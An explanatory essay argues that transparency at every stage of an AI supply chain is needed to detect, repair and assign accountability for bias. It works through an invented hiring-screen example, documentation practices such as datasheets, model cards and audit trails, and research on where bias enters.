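# Transparency at every stage of AI development and deployment as a condition for accountability and for correcting bias

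## The claim and the terms it uses

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the availability of information about an AI system and how it was made to people outside the team that holds that information. The information can concern the data the system learned from, the tests its makers ran, the settings a customer chose or the results the system produces in daily use. Many governments, companies and researchers now hold that transparency must cover every stage of development and deployment, because otherwise nobody can find and correct a system's biases or hold the right people accountable for them. This strong claim depends on facts about how organisations build and use AI systems.

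### The stages of an AI system

In an invented case, a model company trains a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then read and write text. A software vendor uses that model to build a hiring screen, a product that reads CVs and scores each from 0 to 100. A haulage firm buys the screen and sets it to reject every applicant who scores below 70. A woman applies for a job in the firm's dispatch office, scores 66 and receives a rejection by email.

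The model company and the vendor are both developers, meaning organisations that build a model or a product containing one. The haulage firm is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions or services. The model company supplies a foundation model, a large general model that other organisations adapt or build on. The vendor uses another company's model largely because of cost. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few makers of hiring software have that much to spend.

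The vendor first decides that the screen should predict which applicants a recruiter would invite to interview, which is not quite the same as predicting who would do the job well. The model company then gathers text from across the internet and filters it, while the vendor collects old CVs from its customers. Each CV needs a label, the right answer for the system to learn from, which here is whether a recruiter invited that person to interview. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the examples better. The first round of training for a foundation model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

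Evaluation follows, in which the developer tests the model and may train it again. Adaptation is further training for a narrower job, and here the vendor trains the foundation model on its labelled CVs. Configuration covers choices that leave the model unchanged. The vendor writes a system prompt (standing instructions that users of the product usually never see), and the haulage firm picks its cut-off of 70. The firm starts screening actual applicants only after this. Monitoring, the last stage, means watching the results and changing the system when they go wrong.

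The stages often overlap and repeat, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages. If the vendor retrains its screen each year on the haulage firm's latest decisions, the results of one year's use become training data for the next. The same foundation model may also behave differently in two products, because a system contains more than its model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

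An AI supply chain, or chain for short, is all the organisations and steps that contribute to a system. Upstream means nearer to the source of data and models, and downstream means nearer to the people affected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual links as foundation model providers, vendors who fine-tune the models, platform operators and, at the end, deployers, all of whom share responsibility for one composite system. Real hiring chains can be longer than the invented one. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports more than 250 commercial AI tools for personnel work, and describes screening in which one supplier's program extracts the facts from a CV and another's ranks the candidates.

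### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's outcomes or errors. A bias is a systematic disparity that the system's legitimate purpose does not justify. Bias also includes systematic differences in how a system portrays groups, such as an image generator drawing only men when asked for engineers.

The haulage firm can show why the two need separate names. Suppose it also uses the screen to choose lorry drivers, and instructs the screen to pass everyone who holds a heavy-goods licence and nobody else. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. Sixty of the men hold the licence and thirty of the women, so the screen selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the selection-rate ratio:

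30% ÷ 60% = 0.5

That is a large disparity, but the screen's purpose justifies it, because the firm cannot lawfully put an unlicensed driver on the road and the screen treats every licence-holder alike. If the firm applied the same rule to the same two hundred people for jobs in the dispatch office, where nobody drives, the ratio would again be 0.5, but the disparity would be a bias because the rule serves no purpose in the job.

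In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US court ruled against an employer's high-school diploma requirement because it excluded more applicants of some races than of others and the needs of the business did not justify it. US employment guidelines include a rule of thumb that follows the same two steps, checking first for a disparity and then for a justification. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, the employer must show that its procedure is related to the job, but the low rate alone does not settle whether the procedure is justified.

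Definitions of bias vary, and some disputes about biased AI are about what the word means. The standards bodies ISO and IEC define bias as any "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", a definition that *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) adopts. By that standard, the licence rule is biased even when the job is driving. So is every bank's loan system, because its purpose is to tell applicants apart, as *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) observes. Other definitions consider whether the difference is justified. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) separates "explainable" discrimination, which some relevant attribute justifies, from unexplainable discrimination. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias more strictly, as an unjustified *direct* causal effect. In their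 terms, Duke Power had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity, but no racial bias in hiring. They add that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that data cannot answer.

Disclosing the lists of applicants and of those selected lets anyone compute a ratio. To judge whether the ratio reflects a bias, a person must also know what requirement produced it and what that requirement was for.

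### Five premises

The argument for transparency at every stage then runs as follows.

1. Bias can enter at one stage and show at another.
2. Several organisations hold the information about the stages, and each holds only a part.
3. Nobody can reliably detect bias without that information.
4. Nobody can repair a bias at its source without knowing the source.
5. Nobody can hold an actor to account for a choice that no one can establish and attribute to that actor.

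Hence transparency must cover the whole chain.

Suppose the recruiters whose decisions became the vendor's labels tended to pass over people with gaps in their employment, and more women than men had such gaps. The screen would learn to mark gaps down. The vendor would see only a slightly lower score. That score would become a rejection only when the haulage firm chose its cut-off, leaving the woman who scored 66, after two years at home with a child, four points short. The bias would come from the labels but become visible only when the firm used the scores. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a more awkward possibility, in which a CV reader, a ranking program and an employer's threshold each appear unbiased when tested alone but discriminate in combination, so there is no single faulty part to find. Their evidence is a review of literature and regulations, which makes the pattern plausible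 but doesn't measure how common it is.

The firm has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model company, but the applicant has no contract with the vendor or the model company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe how an organisation sees little of the chain beyond its own contractual partners.

The remaining premises tie information to three tasks. In detection, the haulage firm can count how many women and men it rejects, but the count will not show that employment gaps are causing the difference. In repair, the firm could lower its cut-off to 65 and let the applicant through, but the vendor's labels would still lower the scores of people with gaps at every other customer. Kumar et al. (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue on these grounds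 that providers should disclose who supplies whom, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can identify the actors, trace causes and apply a remedy where it will work.

The third task is accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The Alan Turing Institute's teaching text *Accountability in AI* uses almost the same example. A rejected job applicant asks whether the CV filter discriminated, and the people who run the filter answer with logged records of what they did to prevent bias. In this example, the records vindicate them. If the filter had discriminated, the applicant would need the same records, but the people who run it would have a reason to withhold them.

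These premises can fail separately. An outsider may detect the bias without inside information by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in an employment gap and comparing the scores. That would weaken the premise about detection but not the one about repair. A court that makes an employer pay for discriminatory results, whoever caused them, has imposed a consequence without tracing a choice back to the vendor. If enough such routes exist, the conclusion narrows from "transparency at every stage, for every purpose" to a more selective requirement. Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion requires only that the information reach whoever does the detecting, repairing or judging, not that anyone publish everything.

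In this claim, a "precondition" is a necessary condition, something without which a result cannot come about. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. A lorry needs fuel to run, but fuel is not sufficient, since the engine may be broken. Similarly, if the vendor published its labels, its tests and its system prompt, the haulage firm could read them all and still leave its cut-off unchanged. This is no objection to the claim, and its defenders mostly concede that transparency is not sufficient. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting AI systems, describes transparency as a foundation for accountability but says in the same chapter that it is "not sufficient" to ensure good outcomes. Sharma and Molamohammadi go further. They argue that even if every party to a hiring chain cooperated fully, no single one would see enough to audit the whole, so someone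 would still have to combine what each party knows.

One clear case in which somebody corrected a bias at its source without knowing the source would refute the strict version of the repair premise. A few lucky finds would not refute the premise about detection, because it contains the word "reliably". That makes it a matter of degree, which only evidence on how often outside methods succeed can settle.

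"Every stage" includes records that may not help explain a particular fault, such as records of the system prompt when the fault lies in the labels. The usual reason for including them is that nobody knows beforehand where the fault will lie, and people cannot always reconstruct records afterwards. Partnership on AI warns that some information "may be irretrievably lost" when a team builds first and documents later. This seems the best reason for starting at the beginning, though it supports *keeping* records at every stage more directly than disclosing them.

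### From ethics principles to a demand for law

The claim developed in the statements of AI principles that companies, governments and campaign groups issued in the late 2010s. Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, cite a collection of 50 such statements, 47 of which mention transparency, and two other surveys in which 87% and 88% did. They also cite older consumer credit statutes and European data protection law as signs of a shift towards using documents to provide transparency in practice.

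Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modelled on the electronics industry's safety sheets, to record where a dataset came from and what it was for. Mitchell and colleagues followed with model cards, which briefly summarise a model's intended uses and test results. Partnership on AI, a body whose partners include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, set up the ABOUT ML project to merge these efforts into common practice for the whole life of a machine-learning system. Raji and Yang, whose paper introduced the project, wrote that without shared details, people may unknowingly misuse a system, and its results become "difficult to hold accountable". They also wrote that to reduce bias, developers must *first* work within a framework that provides accountability, and that transparency is the way to build one. Under the project's guide, documentation accordingly begins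 with the system's purpose, largely before anyone writes code, and continues through monitoring.

Government bodies extended the idea from one developer's process to the whole supply chain. *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports that many respondents to a US government consultation wanted accountability to cover a system's entire life and all the organisations involved. The agency's reasons are that a system's actual effects depend on its context, which deployers control, and that deployers may also adapt a model in ways that reduce or worsen dangers already in it.

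The newest official version of the claim comes from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), the committee called for mandatory transparency requirements "across the AI lifecycle" and for due diligence duties on actors at all stages of the supply chain. It considers British law to apply mainly at the point of deployment. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it complains that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm. This complaint is as much about liability as about access to information, and a legislature could partly address it by shifting liability to developers without requiring any new disclosure.

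There is wider agreement that AI should be transparent than on what transparency requires. In 2019 Raji and Yang found no consensus on which documentation practices worked best, and little understanding of what basic information a developer should disclose. In a February 2026 paper, the British technology trade association techUK noted that people increasingly present transparency as a "prerequisite" for trust and the protection of rights, but judged it "poorly defined and unevenly applied in practice".

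## What transparency means: which information, for whom, in what detail

People use "transparency" for at least four activities, which may be why techUK found the term poorly defined. A company can publish information about a system, explain a single decision, keep records that connect an outcome to what came before it, or let outsiders examine the system. The companies behind the haulage firm's hiring screen could do any one of these without doing the others.

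### Four activities with one name

Suppose the vendor publishes a web page stating that it trained its CV-screening tool on 10,000 CVs, and that the tool suits office jobs and passed a fairness test. A firm choosing between products learns roughly what the tool is for and what the vendor claims about it. Nobody can tell from the page whether the claims are true, or how the tool handled any particular CV.

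The woman who scored 66 wants to know why the firm rejected her. An explanation would include the facts that made the difference, for example that the same CV without the two-year gap would have scored 74. She could then dispute the result. She still would not know how the penalty for gaps arose or whether the screen treats women worse than men, since establishing the latter requires examining many decisions.

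Traceable records connect an applicant's rejection to the version of the screening system that scored her, the cut-off on that day, the data used to build that version and the people who approved each of them. They show what happened, in what order and on whose authority. But a vendor can keep excellent records and share them with no one, so a traceable system may still not be transparent to anyone outside the company.

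A researcher who can inspect the screening tool can test it directly, for instance with paired CVs. Such tests can settle questions that nobody at the vendor thought of or wanted to answer. They won't show why the vendor chose its labels or who agreed to them.

Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, reserve "transparency" for disclosed information and call access "inspectability". They think disclosure alone gives outsiders very little basis for judging a complex system, with source code as their example. One piece of code trains the model and another runs the finished model on new cases. Reading the training code is not sufficient, because developers usually keep the settings and fairness measures outside it, and with some methods even the order of the data changes the resulting model.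 It is also usually unnecessary, since a tester can feed the finished system artificial cases and watch the results.

### What the documents contain

The earliest useful document is written before any data exists and sets out what the system should achieve, for whom and in what surroundings. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that admits 50 employees to a well-lit building, which would be mostly useless for finding criminals in video from public places. For the hiring screen, this document would record the vendor's decision to predict interview invitations.

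*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) groups its questions about a dataset under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. If the vendor answered them for its CVs, a reader would learn how many there are, what larger set they come from, what label each one carries, what errors the vendor knows of, and which subpopulations the dataset identifies and in what proportions. The reader would also learn who collected the data, how, over what period and for what pay. If the vendor answered candidly, the datasheet would show that the labels are recruiters' decisions, which is probably the most useful single fact about this screen. It might also give the share of women, but it would give the share of people with employment gaps only if the vendor had already thought of them as a group.

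Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets to prove what a dataset contains or to track its versions. Many datasheets are also incomplete where it matters most for bias. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that documentation on public repositories was most complete on a dataset's uses and motivation, and least complete on data collection and processing.

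A model card describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a record of one or two pages with nine sections: the model and its version, its intended uses, the groups and conditions that may affect its performance, the metrics and decision thresholds, the evaluation data, the training data, the test results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The card should report results for single groups and for combinations of groups. The paper illustrates why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. The judges saw that the company employed many women and many Black people, but missed that a Black woman had no chance of a job there.

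Results by group can still miss a bias that the test data shares. If the vendor measures accuracy by how often the screen agrees with recruiters, and the recruiters passed over people with gaps, the screen will look accurate for both women and men because it repeats the recruiters' decisions. A reader could suspect this only if the vendor explained in the section on evaluation data where its labels came from. Mitchell and colleagues ask for less information about training data than about evaluation data. They concede that it "may not be possible to provide in practice" and accept a breakdown by group or other factor as a minimum.

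System cards cover a model and the safeguards and instructions around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It describes the training data in a paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The bias tests take up several pages. One uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political viewpoints to check whether the model treats both sides alike. Another uses questions that the accompanying text does not answer, such as which of two people, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful, and measures whether wrong answers lean towards stereotypes.

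Anthropic reports many results both with and without the system prompt of its consumer product. In multi-turn test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without the prompt and 94% with it on claude.ai. A hiring vendor that built on this model would write its own prompt, so neither set of results would describe its product.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes system cards that software generates and signs at every release. Each card would list the versions of the model and its guardrails (filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs), the origin of the data, test results, hazards and contacts, so a customer could compare two releases line by line. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because answering the questions by hand makes a dataset's creators reflect on their choices and perhaps change them. The two positions fit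 different kinds of information, since software will record a version number more reliably than an engineer, but only a person can explain why the vendor used interview invitations as labels.

Another complaint about all of these cards, made in *Policy Cards* (2025), is that they describe a system without setting binding rules for its use. The haulage firm could have a complete set and find nothing in them about whether a person must read a CV before the firm rejects it.

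Settings change more often than models do, so they need a dated change log. A published system prompt shows only the standing instructions at one time. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes turning the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps into a dated history, so that anyone can compare versions. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for instance, Anthropic added a long passage against reproducing lyrics. A similar history for the hiring screen would show the day the vendor added, say, an instruction to favour "continuous experience".

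Decision logs come last and record each use. The entry for the woman's application would hold her CV, the time, the version of the screen, her score, the cut-off and the rejection. The other documents contain nothing about her in particular. The firm can also combine the entries to calculate selection rates by group, provided it knows which group each applicant belongs to.

### An audit trail and one of its entries

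Most of these documents describe a system at a single moment, and different organisations hold them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a way to combine the facts in one chronological record. Software writes an entry whenever somebody registers a dataset, a training run starts, a test finishes or a setting changes. People add entries for their own decisions. An Approval authorises something, a RiskWaiver permits a departure from the normal controls under stated conditions, and an Attestation is a formal statement, for example that the data licences are in order.

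Suppose the haulage firm tried out the screen with a cut-off of 65, and its recruitment manager raised this to 70 a week before the launch. With the paper's core fields and invented values, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Value | What an investigator gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | evt-0412 | A reference for other entries |
| timestamp | 2026-03-02, 09:14 UTC | The change came before the first rejection |
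| system | hiring-screen | The software concerned |
| actor | recruitment manager, haulage firm | Who made the change |
| event_type | ServingConfigChanged | A setting changed, not the model |
| model_id | cv-ranker-v3 | The version in place at the time |
| dataset_id | vendor-cvs-2025 | A route back to the CVs and labels |
| deployment_id | haulage-dispatch | This customer's installation, not another's |
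| details | cut-off 65 → 70 | The change itself |
| prev_hash | 9c1e… | A link to the entry before |
| curr_hash | 4b7a… | A seal on this entry |
| sig (optional) | the firm's digital signature | Which organisation wrote the entry |

When the woman complains, an investigator can find every entry for this deployment and see that her score of 66 would have passed under the trial cut-off. The manager's reason is missing and belongs in an Approval entry, which records who owns the decision, the rationale, the scope and any supporting documents. The paper suggests that rules for high-risk sectors could require an approval before any launch. The investigator can use the dataset number to trace the vendor's labels, but the trail gives only the order of events, so the investigator would need other evidence to show that the labels lowered the woman's score.

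A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters the 70 in this entry, anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the hash no longer matches. A person who controls the whole file could hide the change by recomputing that hash and every later one. Stronger versions of the design therefore add signatures or lodge evidence with an outside timestamping service. None of this stops a manager from entering a false reason.

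If the vendor refuses to show the firm its CVs, it could publish a signed pointer that gives the location of an entry in its own log and a few harmless facts, such as the model version and a hash of the dataset. An auditor could then check that the firm's and the vendor's records are consistent without reading any CVs.

A small open-source program that accompanies the paper shows that developers can add such a trail to common tools with few changes to their code. The paper leaves it to future experiments to test whether having a trail changes anyone's conduct. The program's log of individual requests keeps hashes, timings and a short text preview that the operator can hide. This protects applicants' privacy, but an investigator who wanted the woman's actual score would need the fuller log behind it.

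### How much of the data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches different purposes of data transparency to the least disclosure that would serve each one. It distinguishes describing training data from giving access to it, and divides the two into five levels. The two right-hand columns below apply these levels to the vendor's CVs.

| Level | What an outsider receives | Could it reveal an under-represented group? | Could it reveal a faulty label? |
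|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Size, sources, processing, presence of personal data | Only if the vendor reports shares by group | Only if the vendor knows of the fault and admits it |
| Supply-chain description | Who collected and labelled the data, how, and on what terms | It may give hints, such as CVs from a single region | It may give grounds for suspicion, such as recruiters' decisions serving as labels |
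| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Hardly, since answers concern single items | No |
| Partial access | Some of the data, or instructions for generating it | Yes, with a large random sample | Sometimes, if the sample includes labels and enough cases |
| Full access | All the data for one or more parts of training and testing | Yes | Yes, given an independent standard for the right label |

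To judge how well a dataset represents a population, Shen and colleagues conclude, an auditor needs all of it or a large enough random sample. A few examples that the developer has picked to show the format will not do. How large is large enough depends on the fault. Suppose women with employment gaps supplied 10% of the vendor's CVs but make up 20% of the people who apply for such jobs. An auditor who draws 400 CVs at random will find about 40 from this group, and the usual 95% margin of error on the share is

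1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points, which is easily precise enough to expose the shortfall. To examine how recruiters labelled the group, the auditor has only those 40 CVs. If 30% of them carry an invitation to interview, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.14

and the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 44%. The sample reveals that the group is too small, but could easily miss that recruiters treated it badly. Even with every CV, the auditor would need some idea of what the labels should have been, for example from other recruiters who judge the same CVs with the dates removed.

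Shen and colleagues hold that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, partly because a developer can give a small group extra weight during training. They add that no transparency requirement currently covers such choices in the design of the training algorithm. They also warn that outsiders can rarely check a description of data against the finished model. A model may have learned from a document that it never repeats, and questioning it will not reveal whether the labellers received the pay that the developer reports.

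### Who can use what

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that one short model card would serve engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by the model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. These readers need different things, and detail that helps one may be useless or harmful in the hands of another.

Before it buys, the haulage firm needs test results by group, intended uses and known limits in a form that lets it compare products. Partnership on AI reports that people in procurement want test results when they invite bids. Members of the public rarely read such material, but they benefit when someone like Willison reads it for them. That works only if the documents are open to everyone and easy to compare.

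Auditors can do far more with raw records and direct access, though how deep their access to the model must go depends on the evidence on detecting bias. They can also work under a duty of confidentiality, which matters because some material should never be public. Partnership on AI gives the example of a dataset for training medical image recognition. Publishing it would make a system more transparent but violate the privacy of many patients. The vendor's CVs are a similar case. A regulator needs much the same material as an auditor, plus the power to demand it from an unwilling company. Hauer and colleagues leave lawmakers to decide who may see what, and sort the possible measures into cheap and expensive ones so that the burden can be proportionate to the risk.

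The vendor's average accuracy is of little use to the rejected applicant. She needs the reasons for her own result, the name of someone who can change it and, if she complains, evidence that her complaint had an effect. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) criticizes datasheets and model cards for not linking a particular person's contribution to a later change in a system. He proposes a ledger that would do so. It would link her complaint about the gap to the retrained screen and to a before-and-after test with paired CVs, which the vendor would repeat at each new release. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban planning projects and has not yet evaluated it in a live system.

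### Three hard cases

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights but keep the training data secret. If the foundation model behind the hiring screen were released this way, researchers could run millions of test CVs through it without permission, and the company could not quietly alter the copy they were testing. But they could not trace a bias they found back to the text it came from. They would also learn nothing about the vendor's later training on CVs, which produced a different set of weights. Such a model is open to inspection but barely traceable, so calling it simply "transparent" or "opaque" would mislead. A developer can offer both inspection and traceability, as OLMo's developers did by releasing the model's weights and documenting the composition of its training text, their filters and their training settings.

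Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a published system prompt is accurate and complete. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5 mentioned a tool with which the model can end an abusive conversation, and the prompt for Fable 5.1 did not. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about the tool, its output included detailed rules for using it and a statement that they came from extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished, although his evidence for what they contain is the model's own output, which may be wrong. He was more successful in confirming a passage that Anthropic had published. The prompt includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog, and when he typed it in, the reply was almost identical to the sample answer. Such tests can show that the model is using a published instruction, but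 not that there are no others. If the hiring vendor published a prompt that never mentioned employment gaps, an applicant would have to trust that it was complete, unless an auditor could compare the text with a record that the vendor's system made when the prompt went live.

The haulage firm's rejection email might tell the applicant that she scored 66 and needed 70. Both facts would be new to her, but she would have received the same email if she had lost the points for a missing qualification or because the program misread her CV. A reason explains a decision only if a different cause would have produced a different reason. If the firm added that she lost eight points for the two-year gap, she could challenge the penalty, and her lawyer would know to ask how other applicants with gaps had fared.

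## How bias enters at each stage

The argument's first premise is that bias can enter at one stage and appear at another, as it did for the rejected applicant. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) name seven points where a machine-learning system can go wrong for some group. They call all seven "biases", although a legitimate purpose may justify some of the resulting disparities.

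### Before training

Historical bias arises even when developers sample and measure everything correctly, because the world they record is unequal. For example, word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it, so embeddings trained on one decade's text reproduce that decade's associations, such as "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. A datasheet listing the text's sources and dates would help readers anticipate this, but would not tell them what to do about it. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, ask whether an image search for "CEO" should match that figure. Google changed its results to show more women. Developers can make such a choice visible by writing in the statement of the system's aim whether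 it should copy the world or depart from it.

Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some group. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in the widely used ImageNet collection came from the United States, against 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on them was significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Even a proportional sample can contain too few examples of a group. If pregnant people make up 5% of a population and 5% of a medical dataset, the model still has little data from which to learn about pregnancy. A count of examples by group, which the developer usually has, exposes the shortage when combined with the deployer's knowledge of whom the system will affect.

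Many systems learn from a recorded proxy for the thing that matters. Measurement bias arises when the proxy is more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose workers at a northern and a southern factory each make 50 errors a month, but managers check 80% of the work in the north and 20% in the south. They will log about 40 errors in the north and 10 in the south, and a model trained on the logs will rate the northern workers as four times as careless. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, relied on arrests as a measure of crime, although police patrol minority communities more heavily. It wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk significantly more often than white ones. A US health-care algorithm had a similar fault because it predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Even a complete copy of the factory logs would not expose the bias, since every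 entry is accurate. An investigator also needs to know how each label was produced, including whom the managers checked and how often.

### In training, testing and use

A model can work badly for some groups, even if all groups are equally common in its data, when the same fact means different things in each. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. Doctors use HbA1c, a blood measure, to diagnose and monitor diabetes, but its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model may not be the best one for any group. In Chicago, researchers hired local experts to read tweets by gang-involved young people and learned that some phrases that might sound aggressive elsewhere were a local rapper's lyrics. Test results by group would show that a general-purpose model does badly on such tweets, but a reader would also need to know the composition of the training data to tell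 whether the cause is too few examples or the use of one model for groups that differ.

Learning bias comes from choices about how a model is trained. Developers often shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and a model with less capacity retains more of what it learned about common cases than about rare ones. Some methods for protecting the privacy of people in the data also make a model less accurate for small groups, because they reduce the influence of under-represented examples. Average accuracy can hide these losses because the cases are rare. A training log with results by group before and after the change would show them.

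Poor tests mostly let a bias through and do not create it. Dark-skinned women appear in 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common benchmarks for software that analyses faces. A program that misjudged every one of these women and nobody else would score

100% − 7.4% = 92.6%

on Adience and 95.6% on IJB-A. Commercial products did in fact perform drastically worse on dark-skinned women, as Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018, and the benchmarks had given developers little reason to notice. Over time such a benchmark does more than miss the fault, because developers keep the designs that score well on it. A model card exposes this evaluation bias if it gives the make-up of the test set and a separate score for each group.

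Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than the task its makers built and tested it for. Judges, for instance, have used scores that predict future crime to help decide sentence lengths. Suppose the hiring vendor meant its scores to help a recruiter who reads every CV, but the haulage firm rejects people on the score alone. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. At the trial cut-off of 65, 60 men and 54 women pass, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.90. At 70, 40 men and 26 women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.65, well under the four-fifths rule of thumb, although the data and the model have not changed. The vendor's statement of intended use and the firm's log of cut-offs each look harmless alone, so a reviewer needs to read both to see the problem.

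### Two sentences in a system prompt

Deployers can also introduce bias after training, through system prompts. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They described the user to each model with one of 50 demographic descriptors, such as "Hispanic", "Socialist" and "Union Leader", and then asked it for 200 words about each of the 50 groups. They put the description of the user either in the system prompt or in a message from the user.

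A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score for any audience from the highest. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.7 for nationalist readers and 0.1 for everybody else, the range for centrists would be 0.6. The researchers averaged these ranges over the 50 groups, once for system prompts and once for user messages. The table shows how much wider the average range was with system prompts.

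| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's smaller model, showed practically no difference between identifying the user in the system prompt and in a message. In the other five models, descriptions depended more on who the user was when the system prompt identified them, and the effect was larger in each company's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user introduced himself as a nationalist in a message, the description was neutral and nearly the same as the one a socialist received.

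The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the effect may therefore come from that extra instruction rather than from the position of the information. This matters less for the question of where bias enters than for the paper's title, since either way two sentences of configuration changed how a model portrayed people.

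Neumann and colleagues also wrote 40 scenarios, from loans to organ transplants, in which a model had to rank four cases by priority. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when a message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. One of the six pairs of patients changed order, so τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. Across the scenarios, for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved rankings further from those produced without it than stating it in a message did.

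The cases contained no demographic details, and there was no correct order to compare the results with. Neumann and colleagues showed that a patient's priority can depend on who is asking. This is a different fault from favouring one group of patients over another, but it is still worrying in a system that allocates organs.

Inspecting the training data alone could not reveal either effect. A deployer writes its system prompt after training has ended, and the prompt changes neither the model's weights nor its training data. An auditor who read every training document might find plenty of nationalist contempt for centrists, but whether the model reproduces it for a given customer depends on the system prompt. The auditor therefore needs the full prompt used on the day in question, including any parts that other companies added, and a test that compares the system's answers with and without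 it.

### What remains of an upstream correction

An upstream developer may try to remove bias before any customer touches the model. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied what happens to that effort when a customer adapts the model. Let X stand for the facts about a person, X₁ for a sensitive one among them, such as sex, and f_p(X) for the upstream model's output. The developer imposes the constraint

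f_p(X) ⊥ X₁ | Z

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given". In words, anyone who already knows Z learns nothing more about the output by also learning the person's sex. If Z is empty, the model must select women and men at the same rate. If Z is the true outcome, say whether an applicant would do the job well, the model must treat equally good women and men alike, but the overall rates may differ.

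In the paper's mathematical model, a customer keeps the features that the upstream model computes from a person's data and gives them new weights, r. Let ε_p measure how far the upstream model departs from its constraint, and ε_v how far the adapted model departs from the same constraint. The customer also has a fairness goal of its own, about some other attribute, and η_v measures how far the adapted model misses it. Under certain conditions,

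(ε_v ÷ ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights and C₅ and C₆ depend on the features, the weights and the kinds of constraint. The left side means that a customer can undo the upstream constraint, making ε_v much larger than ε_p, but only by using large weights. The right side means that large weights make it harder to keep η_v small. So the constraint does not survive adaptation automatically, yet a customer who removes it has less room to pursue its own goal.

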